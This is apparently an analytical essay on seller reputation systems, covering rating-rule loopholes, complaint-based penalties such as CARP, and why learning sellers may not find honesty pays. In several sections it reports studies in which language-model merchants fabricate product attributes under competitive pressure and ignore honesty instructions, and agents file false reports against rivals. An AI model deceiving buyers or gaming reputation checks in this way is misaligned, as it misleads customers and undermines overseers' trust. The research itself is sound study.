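Tran's results are about the buyer's total gains and losses. They do not guarantee that a seller loses its reputation when it cheats, and a highly rated seller often won't. The term 1 - |r|, which slows the growth of a good rating, also makes that rating fall less after a bad trade. The table shows the effect of the worst possible delivery, calculated from the 2004 settings.

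| Rating before | Rating after | Status after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | -0.90 | Blacklisted |
| 0.50 | -0.48 | Undecided |
| 0.70 | 0.11 | Undecided |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Reputable |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | Reputable |

After one such delivery, the buyer bans any seller rated 0.36 or lower, but a seller rated 0.9 drops only to 0.70, which is still above H. That seller can cheat again and fall to 0.12, and the buyer bans it only after a third such delivery, having lost 378.

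Yu and Singh's older rule has the same weakness. Under it, a bad trade with a step of -0.4 lowers a rating of 0.9 only to 0.83. A small penalty can be reasonable, since one failure after a long run of good deliveries may be bad luck. But, as with the beta score, a seller can build up a high rating and then use it to cheat buyers. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) uses a rule that can instead punish defectors more when their ratings are high.

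### The minimum increase breaks the ceiling

Tran includes a minimum rating increase of 0.005 in the rule but leaves it out of both proofs, where every increase is proportional to the buyer's surplus. With the minimum, a seller can raise its rating by delivering exactly d, even though this gives the buyer no surplus.

Suppose that a seller does this until its rating reaches 0.9, which takes 460 trades. It then makes the worst possible delivery, and its rating falls to 0.703. Each further trade at exactly d multiplies the gap between the rating and 1 by 0.995. The gap has to shrink from 0.297 to 0.1, and

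$$\frac{\ln(0.1/0.297)}{\ln 0.995} \approx 217.1,$$

so after 218 trades the rating is back at 0.9 and the seller can cheat again. The buyer loses 126 in every 219 trades and never gets any of it back. The sixth cheat, on the seller's 1,556th sale, brings the total loss to 756, which is above the ceiling of 720. If trade continues, the loss grows without limit.

The proof is therefore wrong for the rule as published, but the buyer's average loss is small, at 0.58 per trade, or less than 1% of the value it demands. The seller also gains little. At a price of 49, it needs a quality of 43 to deliver a value of exactly 80. A good costs as much to make as its quality, so the seller earns 6 per sale. Delivering a quality of 1 saves it 42 once every 219 sales, which raises its profit by about 3%. The seller would also have to know d very accurately, because the buyer comes out ahead if the repair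 deliveries have an average surplus of even 0.6.

A larger minimum increase would be more dangerous. At 0.05, a seller could repair its rating in 22 trades, and the buyer would lose 5.5 per trade on average. A minimum of zero would solve the problem, but a seller that always delivered exactly what the buyer demanded would never become reputable.

The value estimate (f) also protects the buyer. If the estimate for this seller at a price of 49 is 80 and the learning rate is at its minimum of 0.1, the worst delivery lowers the estimate to 67.4. The seller is still reputable, but any reputable rival with a higher estimate now gets the order. In Tran and Cohen's market, the improving sellers could offer a value of up to 90, so a seller that never delivered more than 80 would get orders mainly through exploration. If the buyer explores in 10% of auctions and chooses among 32 sellers, the 218 repair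 trades would take about 70,000 auctions.

However, this protection depends on competition. The buyer chooses the offer with the highest estimate among the reputable sellers that bid, even if that estimate is below d, so the fall to 67.4 makes no difference if the cheat is the only reputable bidder. A seller that has also sold honestly at 48 can avoid the lowered estimate by bidding 48 next time. If the buyer returns at 49, the estimate recovers to within 1 of its old level after 25 good purchases, long before the rating recovers. A simple improvement would be to refuse any offer with an estimate below d, except when exploring.

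### Making each repair harder than the last

A seller in this example pays the same price for every repair. Its tenth cheat takes 218 trades to undo, just like its first. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, prove that Yu and Singh's rule has the same property. If a good trade has a step of g and a bad one a step of -b, the number of good trades needed to undo one bad trade is

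$$\frac{\ln(1-b)}{\ln(1-g)}.$$

With steps of 0.2 for a good trade and -0.4 for a bad one, a seller needs 2.3 good trades to offset one bad trade, so three are always enough, however often the seller has cheated before. A heavier penalty raises the number of good trades needed, but a patient seller can still restore its reputation after each bad trade.

Salehi-Abari and White solve this by changing both steps after each bad trade. The buyer multiplies g by 1 - b and then adds c(1 - b) to b, where c controls how fast the penalty grows. The seller can always recover, but each recovery takes longer. With the same starting steps and c = 0.1, the first cheat takes 5 good trades to undo, the second takes 11 and the third takes 26.

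Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, arrived at a similar rule for language-model agents. In their simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery, agents could report one another for breaking rules, and some filed false reports to get rid of competitors. The best of their methods gives each reporter a reliability score, similar to the beta score, that starts at 2/3. If false reports count the same as true ones, an agent can make a third of its reports false and still keep its starting score. A penalty factor of 3 lowers that share to one in seven. If the penalty also grows with each false report, an agent can't keep up any fixed share indefinitely. Over 1,000 reports, it could file 142 false ones and keep its starting score under the fixed factor, but only 17 under the growing penalty.

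In the simulations, the growing penalty did better than equal weights in 10 of 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt also kept the growth and varied the penalty factor. A factor of 1 was never the best, and 3 was the best in 6 of 9 settings. They ran each setting only four times, and the results did not change smoothly with the factor, so this is better evidence for a factor above 1 than for 3 in particular. The agents were also judging reports rather than goods, and a false report does not have a size the way a shortfall in value does.

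Growing penalties can eventually drag down an honest agent's score, because even honest agents make mistakes and the penalties add up. A simulation of 15 rounds would hardly show this. Under Ye and Steinhardt's formula, a reporter that is wrong 1% of the time falls below its starting score after about 3,200 reports. A buyer that uses such a rule in a long trading relationship needs a way to let old failures lapse.

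### Penalties that shut out good sellers

Tran and Cohen acknowledge that some sellers who deliver poor value are "misguided" rather than dishonest. They set L as low as -0.9 partly to give such sellers time to improve. This works for small shortfalls. The improving sellers in their market started with a quality of 38, which at a price of 38 is worth 76 to the buyer. At λ = 3, a seller could make 35 such sales without being banned, but at λ = 30 the buyer would ban it after three.

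A low L protects a seller much less from a single very bad delivery. Suppose the best kind of seller in that market, with a quality of 45 and a price of 45, loses one in twenty of its parcels. If a lost parcel counts as the lowest possible quality, it is worth -42 to the buyer, and the penalty step is -1.91. The buyer then bans the seller if the first parcel is lost, at any L between -0.9 and -0.7. The seller needs eight successful deliveries before its rating can survive one loss. A buyer that follows the published rule therefore has about a 34% chance (1 - 0.95⁸) of permanently banning this seller within eight purchases.

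Even after that, a buyer that keeps ordering will eventually ban the seller. While the seller's rating is positive, each lost parcel takes 20 successful deliveries to undo, but on average only 19 arrive between one loss and the next. Yet the seller's deliveries, including the lost parcels, have an average value of 83.4, which is more than the buyer demands and more than the fixed-quality sellers can offer without losing money.

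With λ = 1, a lost first parcel would lower the rating only to -0.64, and later losses would take ten deliveries to undo. The seller would probably do well, but at this setting a deliberate cheat can also repair its rating for less than it gained by cheating. No single value of λ solves both problems, because the buyer sees the same worthless delivery whether the parcel was lost or the seller cheated.

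Repetition can distinguish the two sellers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recommends treating honest error differently from persistent error, since a series of poor outcomes is more informative than an isolated one. A buyer could therefore ban a seller only after a second very bad delivery. Each cheating seller would then cost the buyer up to 126 more, while each unlucky but honest seller it kept would be worth 3.4 more per purchase than a fixed-quality seller selling at cost. If half the sellers that fail badly once are honest, the buyer recovers the loss after about 37 further purchases from each honest one, so a second chance is worthwhile for a buyer that trades thousands of times but not for one that needs only ten more deliveries.

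Ye and Steinhardt tested a similarly harsh rule, which removed any agent once a checker rejected one of its reports. This rule often worked best when many agents were deliberately abusing the reporting system, but it also removed honest agents for occasional mistakes. In one social media setting, it caught about as many bad agents as the growing penalty but removed roughly twice the share of good ones. In one chatbot setting, it did worse than removing agents at random.

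## Penalties when complaints are unreliable

Tran and Cohen's buyers judged every delivery correctly. A platform that scores sellers for all its buyers rarely has such accurate information. It relies on complaints, and some buyers complain about good deliveries while others don't report bad ones.

If the platform lowers a seller's public reputation in proportion to complaints, honest sellers lose reputation too. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, an honest seller gets 50 complaints per 1,000 sales. Doubling the penalty to deter cheats also doubles the reputation that the honest seller loses from those complaints. This loss can be considerable. In the model of eBay in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a seller's first negative rating lowers both its sales and its price.

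### What deterrence costs an honest seller

In *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), Dellarocas studied markets where all sellers are equally able and only their effort is hidden. He found that even the best reputation system falls short of what sellers could achieve if they could commit to honest work. The shortfall depends on how often hard-working sellers get undeserved bad ratings. His working paper on the same model, *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (2003), gives the formula for this shortfall.

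Suppose that proper effort costs the seller c per sale. The chance of a bad rating is $p_1$ if the seller makes the effort and $p_0$ if it doesn't. Skimping saves c but raises the chance of a bad rating by $p_0 - p_1$. To make skimping unprofitable, a bad rating must therefore cost the seller at least

$$\frac{c}{p_0-p_1}$$

in future profit. An honest seller still gets a bad rating with probability $p_1$, so on average it loses

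$$\frac{p_1\,c}{p_0-p_1}$$

per sale. Take Tadelis's seller, which spends $5 on shipping and earns $10 from an honest sale. Suppose that 1% of buyers end up dissatisfied if it ships and 99% if it doesn't, and that some buyers then report the opposite of what happened.

| Buyers who misreport | Bad ratings with effort | Bad ratings without effort | Penalty needed | Honest seller's average loss per sale |
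|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 99.0% | $5.10 | $0.05 |
| 5% | 5.9% | 94.1% | $5.67 | $0.33 |
| 20% | 20.6% | 79.4% | $8.50 | $1.75 |

Misreporting hurts the honest seller twice, because it gets more bad ratings and each one has to cost more.

In the best outcome that Dellarocas found, a seller with a clean record always makes the effort. A seller with bad ratings makes the effort less often, and buyers, who expect this, bid less. Buyers can't tell bad luck from cheating, so they have to bid less in either case. Otherwise, a seller could cheat and hope to pass for unlucky.

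In this model, a system that shows only the latest rating can do as well as one that shows the seller's entire history. The seller has no hidden talent for buyers to discover, and it decides at every sale whether to make the effort, so it needs an incentive each time.

Missing complaints do less damage than false ones, at least in theory. Suppose that only half of the buyers who get bad goods report it, and that the platform counts silence as satisfaction. This halves both $p_1$ and $p_0$. The penalty must double, but an honest seller suffers it half as often, so its average loss stays the same. However, the larger penalty only works if the seller has enough future profit to lose. With the 1% and 99% figures, and a seller that trades often, buyers must value a good delivery at 1.04 times the cost of effort or more if everyone reports, and at 2.08 times or more if half do.

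### CARP: a noise floor and a rising penalty

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty) for a platform that can't check sellers' claims. The sellers are language-model agents that write their own product listings and may invent attributes, such as "organic" or "fully waterproof". Each round, the platform sees only what share of each seller's buyers complain.

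Let F be the seller's fabrication level, meaning the share of the claims it adds to a listing that are false, and let S be its public reputation, from 0 to 1. The share of buyers it misleads is M = b(S)F, where b(S) rises with reputation because a trusted seller reaches more buyers. The complaint rate is then

$$C = p_{det}(S)\,M + p_{false}\,(1-M) + \text{sampling noise}.$$

Here $p_{det}$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains. It falls as S rises, because buyers check trusted sellers less. The other probability, $p_{false}$, is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. After each round, the platform updates the reputation and keeps the result between 0 and 1:

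$$S \leftarrow S + \rho\,(1-S) - P.$$

In every round, S recovers a fixed share of the gap between its current value and 1, set by the natural recovery rate (ρ). Tran and Cohen's seller had to make good deliveries to regain its reputation, but here reputation recovers with time alone.

P is the penalty. A flat penalty is simply P = kC, where k sets its strength. Under it, an honest seller's reputation settles where recovery balances the penalty for false complaints, at $1 - k\,p_{false}/\rho$. CARP uses

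$$P = k\,(1+\kappa S)\,\max(0,\ C-\tau).$$

The tolerated noise floor (τ) is the complaint rate below which a seller receives no penalty. The platform sets τ by estimating $p_{false}$ from the sellers with the lowest complaint rates and adding a safety margin. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, $p_{false}$ was 0.05 and τ was about 0.075.

The slope (κ) makes complaints above the floor count for more when the seller has a high reputation, to make up for the complaints that trusting buyers never file. Yang and colleagues set κ to $p_{det}(0)/p_{det}(1) - 1$, which came to about 3.6. A complaint against a top-rated seller therefore counts about 4.6 times as much as one against a seller with a reputation of zero. Tran and Cohen's penalties, by contrast, shrink at high ratings.

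The floor seems to avoid the trade-off that Dellarocas found because the platform judges many sales together. A single rating is either good or bad, so it leaves no intermediate level to tolerate. Over 1,000 sales, though, an honest seller's complaint rate will be close to 5%, while a heavy liar's will usually be well above it. In exchange, the platform lets every seller lie a little without penalty.

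### An honest and a lying seller over five rounds

Suppose an honest seller and one that fabricates half of the claims it adds both start with a reputation of 1. The floor and slope are those from the experiments. For illustration, let k = 1, ρ = 0.2 and b = 1, let $p_{det}$ be 0.92/(1 + 3.6S), and ignore sampling noise. A misled buyer then complains with probability 0.92 if the seller's reputation is 0, but only 0.2 if it is 1.

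In the first round, the honest seller's complaint rate is 0.05 and the liar's is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125. The flat penalty subtracts these rates directly. CARP subtracts nothing from the honest seller, whose complaint rate is below the floor. The liar's rate is 0.05 above the floor, so CARP subtracts 4.6 × 0.05 = 0.23 from the liar.

| After round | Honest, flat penalty | Lying, flat penalty | Honest, CARP | Lying, CARP |
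|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Under the flat penalty, the honest seller eventually settles at 0.75. Halving that penalty would leave the honest seller at 0.92 after five rounds, but the liar would still be at 0.77. Raising k to 1.84 would match CARP's first-round penalty on the liar, but the honest seller would end up at 0.54.

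CARP does much less about sellers that lie only a little. If a top-rated seller in this example fabricates 10% of its added claims, its complaint rate is 0.065, which is below the floor for penalties. It can fabricate up to a sixth of its claims indefinitely without penalty, while a seller with a reputation near zero can fabricate only about 3%. The platform is therefore most lenient with top-rated sellers, which buyers check least. Changing the slope would not fix this, because the slope multiplies the complaint rate's excess over the floor, which is zero for these sellers.

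Yang and colleagues tested whether a seller would exploit the floor. They told language-model merchants that it existed but not where it was, and instructed them to stay just below it. The merchants badly misjudged its position. They fabricated 47 to 77% of their added claims, lost reputation, and misled 24 to 35% of buyers. Both rates were similar under standard rules without a floor.

According to Yang and colleagues, a seller that calculated perfectly would mislead only 2.3% of buyers, or 8.8% if 30% of misled buyers complained. But no more than 100% of misled buyers can complain about a seller rated zero, so their slope of 3.6 implies that at most 22% complain about a top-rated seller. By their formula, a top-rated seller could then fabricate at least 15% of its claims without penalty, so the 2.3% figure is too optimistic for top-rated sellers, the ones the slope is meant for.

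### The simulated markets

Yang and colleagues built their markets from real catalogues of 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each merchant agent saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings before writing its own listing. The merchants ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

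The first experiment tested whether it was enough for a platform to ask the models to be honest. Even when instructed to list only genuine attributes, the models had fabrication rates of 63 to 80% under competitive pressure. Rewording the instruction helped little, except when it warned that false claims would lead to complaints and penalties. In one setting, that warning lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the rates for the other two models stayed above 70%.

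These numbers probably overstate how readily the models lie, because the prompts contained conflicting instructions. One competitive-pressure prompt stated that the merchant's only objective was to beat its competitors on attractiveness, and the other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers." A merchant that invented attributes was disobeying one instruction but arguably following another. However, real sellers may well give their agents similar instructions.

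The lies usually persuaded other models. When the same four models acted as buyers and chose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, Gemma picked the false listing 80% of the time and the others picked it at least 95% of the time.

The second experiment compared penalties in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds, repeated 30 times. Welfare was the negative of the share of buyers misled plus the share of sales that an honest seller lost to false complaints, so the best possible score was zero. CARP scored highest on all four models and was the only penalty under which honest sellers lost no sales to false complaints.

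| Policy | Share of sales an honest seller kept |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Flat penalty | 91% |
| Average that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Beta reputation score | 96% |
| Penalty once accumulated complaints pass a limit | 96% |
| CARP without the noise floor | 89% |
| CARP | 100% |

The last two rows show what the floor contributes. Without it, the rising severity makes CARP harder on honest sellers than the flat penalty.

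### What the penalty does and what the prompt does

The merchants in the welfare comparison also had a reflection prompt called SPARC. When a merchant's reputation fell, software added a note to its next prompt. The note said that the merchant's reputation and sales had fallen and that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you", and it told the merchant to reverse the change. It didn't mention honesty or fabrication. In a version with memory, the merchant kept seeing a reminder for the rest of the run.

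Every policy faced merchants with SPARC, so the comparison is a fair test of one penalty against another. But it can't show how much of CARP's advantage over no penalty comes from the penalty itself, because without a penalty, reputation never falls and the merchant never receives the note.

A third experiment separated the two with four groups of merchants. In two groups, lying carried no penalty because the experimenters kept reputation high. One of these groups got no extra text, and the other got a placebo, a request of similar length to review how they organised their listings. The remaining two groups faced CARP, one with the placebo and one with SPARC. The placebo appeared in exactly the rounds when SPARC would have.

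| Comparison | Fall in fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Free lying: placebo against no note | -0.04 to 0.02 |
| Placebo: CARP against free lying | About 0 |
| CARP and SPARC with memory, against free lying and placebo | 0.57 and 0.62 for the two open models, 0.17 and 0.34 for the two closed ones |

The penalty alone did almost nothing to make merchants more honest, but it protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants that kept lying. Lying fell only when the merchant also got the note. Without memory, merchants went back to fabricating once their reputation recovered, whereas with memory, Llama's fabrication rate stayed at about 0.20 and Gemma's at about 0.16.

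Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. They also found that merchants under CARP with SPARC explained their changes as attempts to recover lost sales in 62 to 80% of rounds, and rarely cited a rule. But the SPARC note already contains that explanation, along with instructions on how to respond. A merchant that simply obeyed the note would behave the same way and might well give the same reasons. To distinguish obedience from self-interest, the experiment would need another group that received the note while its reputation and sales stayed high.

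Some evidence suggests that the timing and wording of the note matter. When the merchants instead got a constant, general reminder that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, many reasoned about correcting themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 0.5. With SPARC, which gave them a specific instruction after a loss, the rate fell to between 0.06 and 0.31.

A platform can impose CARP on every seller, but it usually can't edit their prompts. A seller's owner might voluntarily add a note like SPARC if lying actually reduced sales. The note can also mislead, since it always attributes the problem to the latest change. An honest seller that receives a run of false complaints could delete a true claim as a result.

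### Where the noise floor can fail

CARP's method for setting the floor works only if near-honest sellers are the largest group in the market. Otherwise the lowest complaint rates may belong to liars. If every seller in the worked example had a reputation of 1 and fabricated half of its added claims, all of them would have complaint rates of about 12.5%. The platform would take this for noise, add its 50% margin, set the floor at nearly 19%, and penalize nobody. The assumption that near-honest sellers are the largest group fits poorly with the paper's own merchants, who fabricated most of the claims they added. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating from a smaller group of the least-complained-about sellers when liars are common, but that still requires some honest sellers. A platform that earns commission on every sale may also have little desire to look for a stricter floor.

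The floor also needs enough sales per round. Suppose an honest seller has only 20 buyers, each with a 5% chance of complaining by mistake. In about 26% of rounds, at least two will complain, which puts the seller at 10% or more, above the floor of 7.5%. With 1,000 buyers, the seller would almost never exceed the floor. Real platforms have similar floors. eBay allows sellers defects in up to 2% of transactions, and Amazon limits a seller's *Order defect rate* to 1% over 60 days, counting negative feedback, guarantee claims and credit card chargebacks. For disputes closed without the seller resolving them, eBay allows 0.3% of transactions or two cases, whichever is higher, so one unresolved dispute doesn't put a small seller over the limit.

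The slope depends on how often misled buyers stay silent, and how this changes with reputation. The platform can't estimate this from complaints alone, because it has no record of which silent buyers were misled. Yang and colleagues therefore assume the rate. They argue that the slope should be positive whenever buyers trust highly rated sellers more, which seems right, but its size could be far off.

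Evidence from eBay suggests that silence can be very common. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) used the pattern and timing of feedback from both sides, including silence, to estimate how satisfied traders were in 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. About 99% of the ratings that buyers left were positive, but only an estimated 79% of buyers were satisfied, while 20% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied. Before hearing from the seller, a very dissatisfied buyer had about a 79% chance of leaving feedback, compared with under 3% for a mildly dissatisfied one.

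In his 2003 working paper, Dellarocas argued that eBay had so few negative ratings because its system kept sellers honest. The later estimates weaken that explanation considerably, although some of the dissatisfied buyers may have misunderstood the listing or how eBay works.

Buyers left negative or neutral feedback in 354 of these auctions, about one for every 30 dissatisfied buyers. If misled buyers complained that rarely and satisfied ones complained 5% of the time, as in CARP's experiments, liars would get fewer complaints than honest sellers. False complaints on eBay must have been much rarer than 5%, since fewer than 1% of all auctions drew any complaint. Even so, eBay could have detected outright fraud far more easily than mild exaggeration. An invented claim such as "organic" is even harder to catch, because the buyer may never discover that it is false.

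### Letting the seller admit a failure first

A platform can also collect better information before punishing anyone. In *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, Jurca and Faltings (2011) have the seller report first. If the seller admits that a delivery failed, it refunds the buyer and the platform records no complaint. If it claims that the delivery was good and the buyer disagrees, one of them must be lying. The platform can't tell which, so it records a negative report against the seller and charges the buyer a small fine.

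This helps an honest seller that loses a parcel, as long as the seller learns of the loss. It refunds the price of the order to the affected buyer and keeps its reputation. The fine also makes false complaints costly, much as losing a deposit would.

The fine discourages true complaints as well as false ones. Jurca and Faltings show that buyers without good alternatives may tolerate occasional cheating without complaining. A buyer that expects to return still has a reason to complain, because once the seller learns that this buyer always reports bad service, the seller no longer profits from cheating it. The mechanism therefore suits a delivery company with regular business customers better than a market like eBay, where most pairs of traders meet only once.

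## Delayed reward: when a learning seller finds honesty worthwhile

A penalty deters a seller only by threatening its future profit. In Dellarocas's model, the seller understands this threat and weighs it against the savings from skimping. A seller that learns by reinforcement has to discover from its own sales that a bad delivery today can lead to fewer orders later.

### The condition for honesty

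In Q-learning terms, the seller's reputation is the state, and delivering well or poorly is the action. Suppose there are only two states: buyers trust the seller, or they have caught it cheating and never buy from it again. An honest sale earns 5. Cheating adds 40 to that, but buyers notice at once.

A seller that is always honest earns 5 in every round, which has a long-run value of

$$5 + 5\gamma + 5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-\gamma}.$$

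A seller that cheats earns 45 and then nothing. Honesty is at least as good if 5/(1 - γ) ≥ 45, so the discount factor (γ) must be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. At γ = 0.8, honesty is worth 25 and cheating 45. At γ = 0.95, honesty is worth 100. For an honest profit of m and an extra gain of G from cheating, the condition is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{G}{m+G}.$$

A business that sells daily and discounts the future by 10% a year has a γ of about 0.9997 per sale, so the chance of another sale usually matters more than ordinary impatience. *Mean Field Equilibrium* (2019) models each seller by its average review and number of reviews, and uses the probability of staying in the market as the discount factor. On this reading, a γ of 8/9 means the seller expects nine sales, including the current one. A seller that knows a sale is its last has no reason to be honest in it.

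The condition gets stricter if buyers miss some cheating. If they detect each cheat with probability q, the seller risks only a fraction q of its future profit, and γ must be at least 8/(8 + q). This minimum is 0.94 if buyers detect half of all cheats and 0.988 if they detect one in ten.

Most reputation systems also punish less severely than this example. In general, honesty pays if

$$G \le \gamma\,\big[V(\text{rating after honesty}) - V(\text{rating after cheating})\big],$$

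where V is the long-run value of having a given rating. With Tran and Cohen's buyers, for example, a highly rated seller can stay reputable even after the worst possible delivery. If it still wins the same orders, the two values are equal, and no γ makes honesty worthwhile.

A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a seller by its score and the amount of evidence supporting that score, both of which bring in more business. An honest seller earns a fee on this business, while a dishonest one can take a larger share of it once. A seller with twice the business therefore has twice as much to lose but can also steal twice as much. With a fee of 5 and a possible haul of 45 per unit of business, and ignoring other costs, the threshold discount factor for honesty is 8/9 at any constant volume.

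A seller has more reason to be honest while its business is growing. Suppose its business will double next round and then stay at that level. Cheating now is worth 45, but one more honest round followed by cheating is worth 5 + 90γ, which is better for any γ above 0.44. A seller with a γ of 0.8 will therefore be honest while its business is growing and cheat when the growth stops. A buyer that sees only its honest record can't distinguish it from a seller that will stay honest.

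### Late ratings

If ratings appear two rounds late, a seller that cheats keeps its customers for two more rounds. It is going to lose them anyway, so it does best to cheat in those rounds too. Honesty then requires

$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma} \ge 45\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2),$$

which simplifies to γ³ ≥ 8/9, or a γ of at least about 0.96. For a delay of D rounds, the condition is $\gamma^{D+1} \ge 8/9$.

| Delay in rounds | Lowest γ for honesty | Sales the seller must expect |
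|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.943 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 51 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 94 |

Most of the increase comes from repeated cheating. If the seller could cheat only once and had to be honest until the rating arrived, a two-round delay would raise the threshold only to about 0.907. A platform could therefore limit the damage by restricting how many orders a seller can take while its earlier deliveries are unrated.

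Some delay can be useful if ratings are noisy. In *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, Dellarocas (2006) showed that a platform can get more cooperation by publishing a summary every few trades, provided that honest sellers earn a high enough margin. Suppose that 5% of honest deliveries get a bad rating by mistake. If one bad rating ends all trade, an honest seller lasts 20 sales on average. If the platform judges ratings in batches of three and excludes the seller only when at least two are bad, an honest seller lasts about 414 sales. But a seller that cheats once in a batch then has only about a 10% chance of exclusion, so its future profit has to be much larger to keep it honest.

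In theory, a sufficiently patient seller can tolerate any fixed delay, because some γ below 1 always satisfies the condition. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extended a classic result on cooperation between patient players to games in which players learn of each other's actions after random lags. Patience may not be enough if buyers learn slowly. According to *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), buyers that see only a limited part of a seller's record, and learn mainly from earlier buyers' choices, can take arbitrarily long to recognize good quality. This delay can eliminate even a patient seller's return on building a reputation.

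### Why a learner may not find out

Satisfying the condition makes honesty the better choice, but a learning seller may not discover this. In the example without delay, if γ is 0.95, honesty is worth 100 and cheating 45. Suppose the seller initially values each action at its immediate profit, 5 for honesty and 45 for cheating, and has a learning rate (α) of 0.1.

Each honest sale moves the value of honesty towards 5 + 0.95 × 45 = 47.75. The target is this low because the seller still expects to cheat on the next sale. Honesty overtakes cheating after 27 honest sales. If the seller explores 10% of the time and then picks one of the two actions at random, only 5% of its sales are honest, so this takes about 540 sales. The other 513 are cheats, and each permanently loses a buyer. A seller with one public reputation would be out of the market after its first cheat and could not use what it had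 learned.

With α = 0.5, four honest sales would be enough, which would take about 80 sales in all. But such a seller would also react strongly to every chance result.

The seller has to try both honesty and cheating to learn how each affects its sales. A seller that has always been honest has no evidence that honesty protects its sales, and one that has always cheated can't tell whether its customers don't come back because of the cheating or because few customers in that market return to any seller.

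A late rating makes matters worse, because Q-learning can then attribute the loss to the wrong action. Suppose ratings take two rounds to appear, and the seller cheats once and then makes two honest deliveries before its buyers leave. After the cheat, the seller has earned 45 and buyers still trust it, so the value of cheating goes up. After the second honest delivery, the seller has earned 5 and has no future sales, so the value of honesty goes down, even though the buyers left because of the cheat.

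Including the unrated deliveries in the description of the situation would fix this. "Trusted" would then split into four situations, one for each combination of the last two deliveries, and a delay of ten rounds would produce 1,024. The seller would have to visit many of them, and each update would pass the loss back only one step. *RUDDER* (2018) proves that, when reward is delayed, the number of updates this kind of learning needs grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

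Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the signal from a delayed reward becomes too diluted to have much effect on much earlier steps. One remedy is to move the reward back to the step that caused it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the RUDDER method predicts the total reward of a whole sequence after each step and credits each step with the change in the prediction. For a seller, the prediction should fall when it ships a defective item, several rounds before buyers stop ordering. The method only works if the seller has enough past sequences, honest and dishonest, to train the predictor. A platform could make the task much easier by telling the seller which order each rating refers to.

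Sellers also lose orders for reasons unrelated to quality. A rival may have bid less, or the buyer may have been exploring. In a market with 32 equally attractive sellers, each loses about 97% of auctions. A seller would have to lose 95 in a row before the probability of that happening by chance fell below 5%.

Language models can have similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues told their merchant agents that sales depended on reputation, but did not tell them that false claims would lower it. The loss of reputation alone did little to make the agents more honest.

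### Tran and Cohen's seller

Tran and Cohen avoided the problem by not having their seller learn about quality at all. For each buyer and good, it learns only which price brings the most immediate profit. A fixed rule, which the seller can choose whether to use, adjusts quality:

- If the seller has sold the good to a buyer before but then loses ten auctions in a row, it raises its production cost, and with it the quality, by 5%.
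- If it wins ten auctions in a row, it cuts production cost and quality by 5%.

They tested this seller in a simulated market with 20 sellers and 40 buyers over 5,000 auctions. Ten sellers offered a fixed quality of 40. The other ten started at 38 and followed the rule. The fixed-quality sellers did better at first, but the adaptive sellers overtook them after about 1,000 auctions. From then on, the adaptive group averaged a profit of about 2.25 from a buyer, compared with about 0.5 for the fixed-quality group.

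The experiment shows that adjusting quality helps a seller compete with sellers that can't. It doesn't test whether reputation makes a seller honest, because the buyers learned value estimates but did not keep ratings. Tran and Cohen expected their sellers to do even better against buyers that kept ratings.

The rule probably worked because sellers lose most auctions. With 20 equally attractive sellers, the chance of losing ten auctions in a row is about 60%, while the chance of winning ten in a row is practically zero. The rule therefore pushes quality up until a buyer begins to favor the seller, and then pushes it down. For example, if the buyer values a good at three times its quality minus its price and demands 80, as in Tran and Cohen's other experiment, a favored seller that starts with a quality of 45 and keeps its price at 45 initially offers a value of 90.

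| Wins in a row | Quality | Profit per sale | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 42.8 | 2.3 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 4.4 | 76.8 |
| 30 | 38.6 | 6.4 | 70.7 |

After 20 wins, the seller no longer satisfies the buyer, but its profit per sale is higher than ever. If the buyer has few good alternatives or is slow to react, quality keeps falling. The seller raises quality again only after ten losses in a row, by which time its rating may have dropped. A 5% cut followed by a 5% rise also leaves quality 0.25% lower than before.

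This seller keeps making cuts until the orders stop, even though it isn't trying to cheat. A seller that counted each cut's effect on later orders could learn to stop earlier.

### Q-learning sellers in a market for manufacturing data

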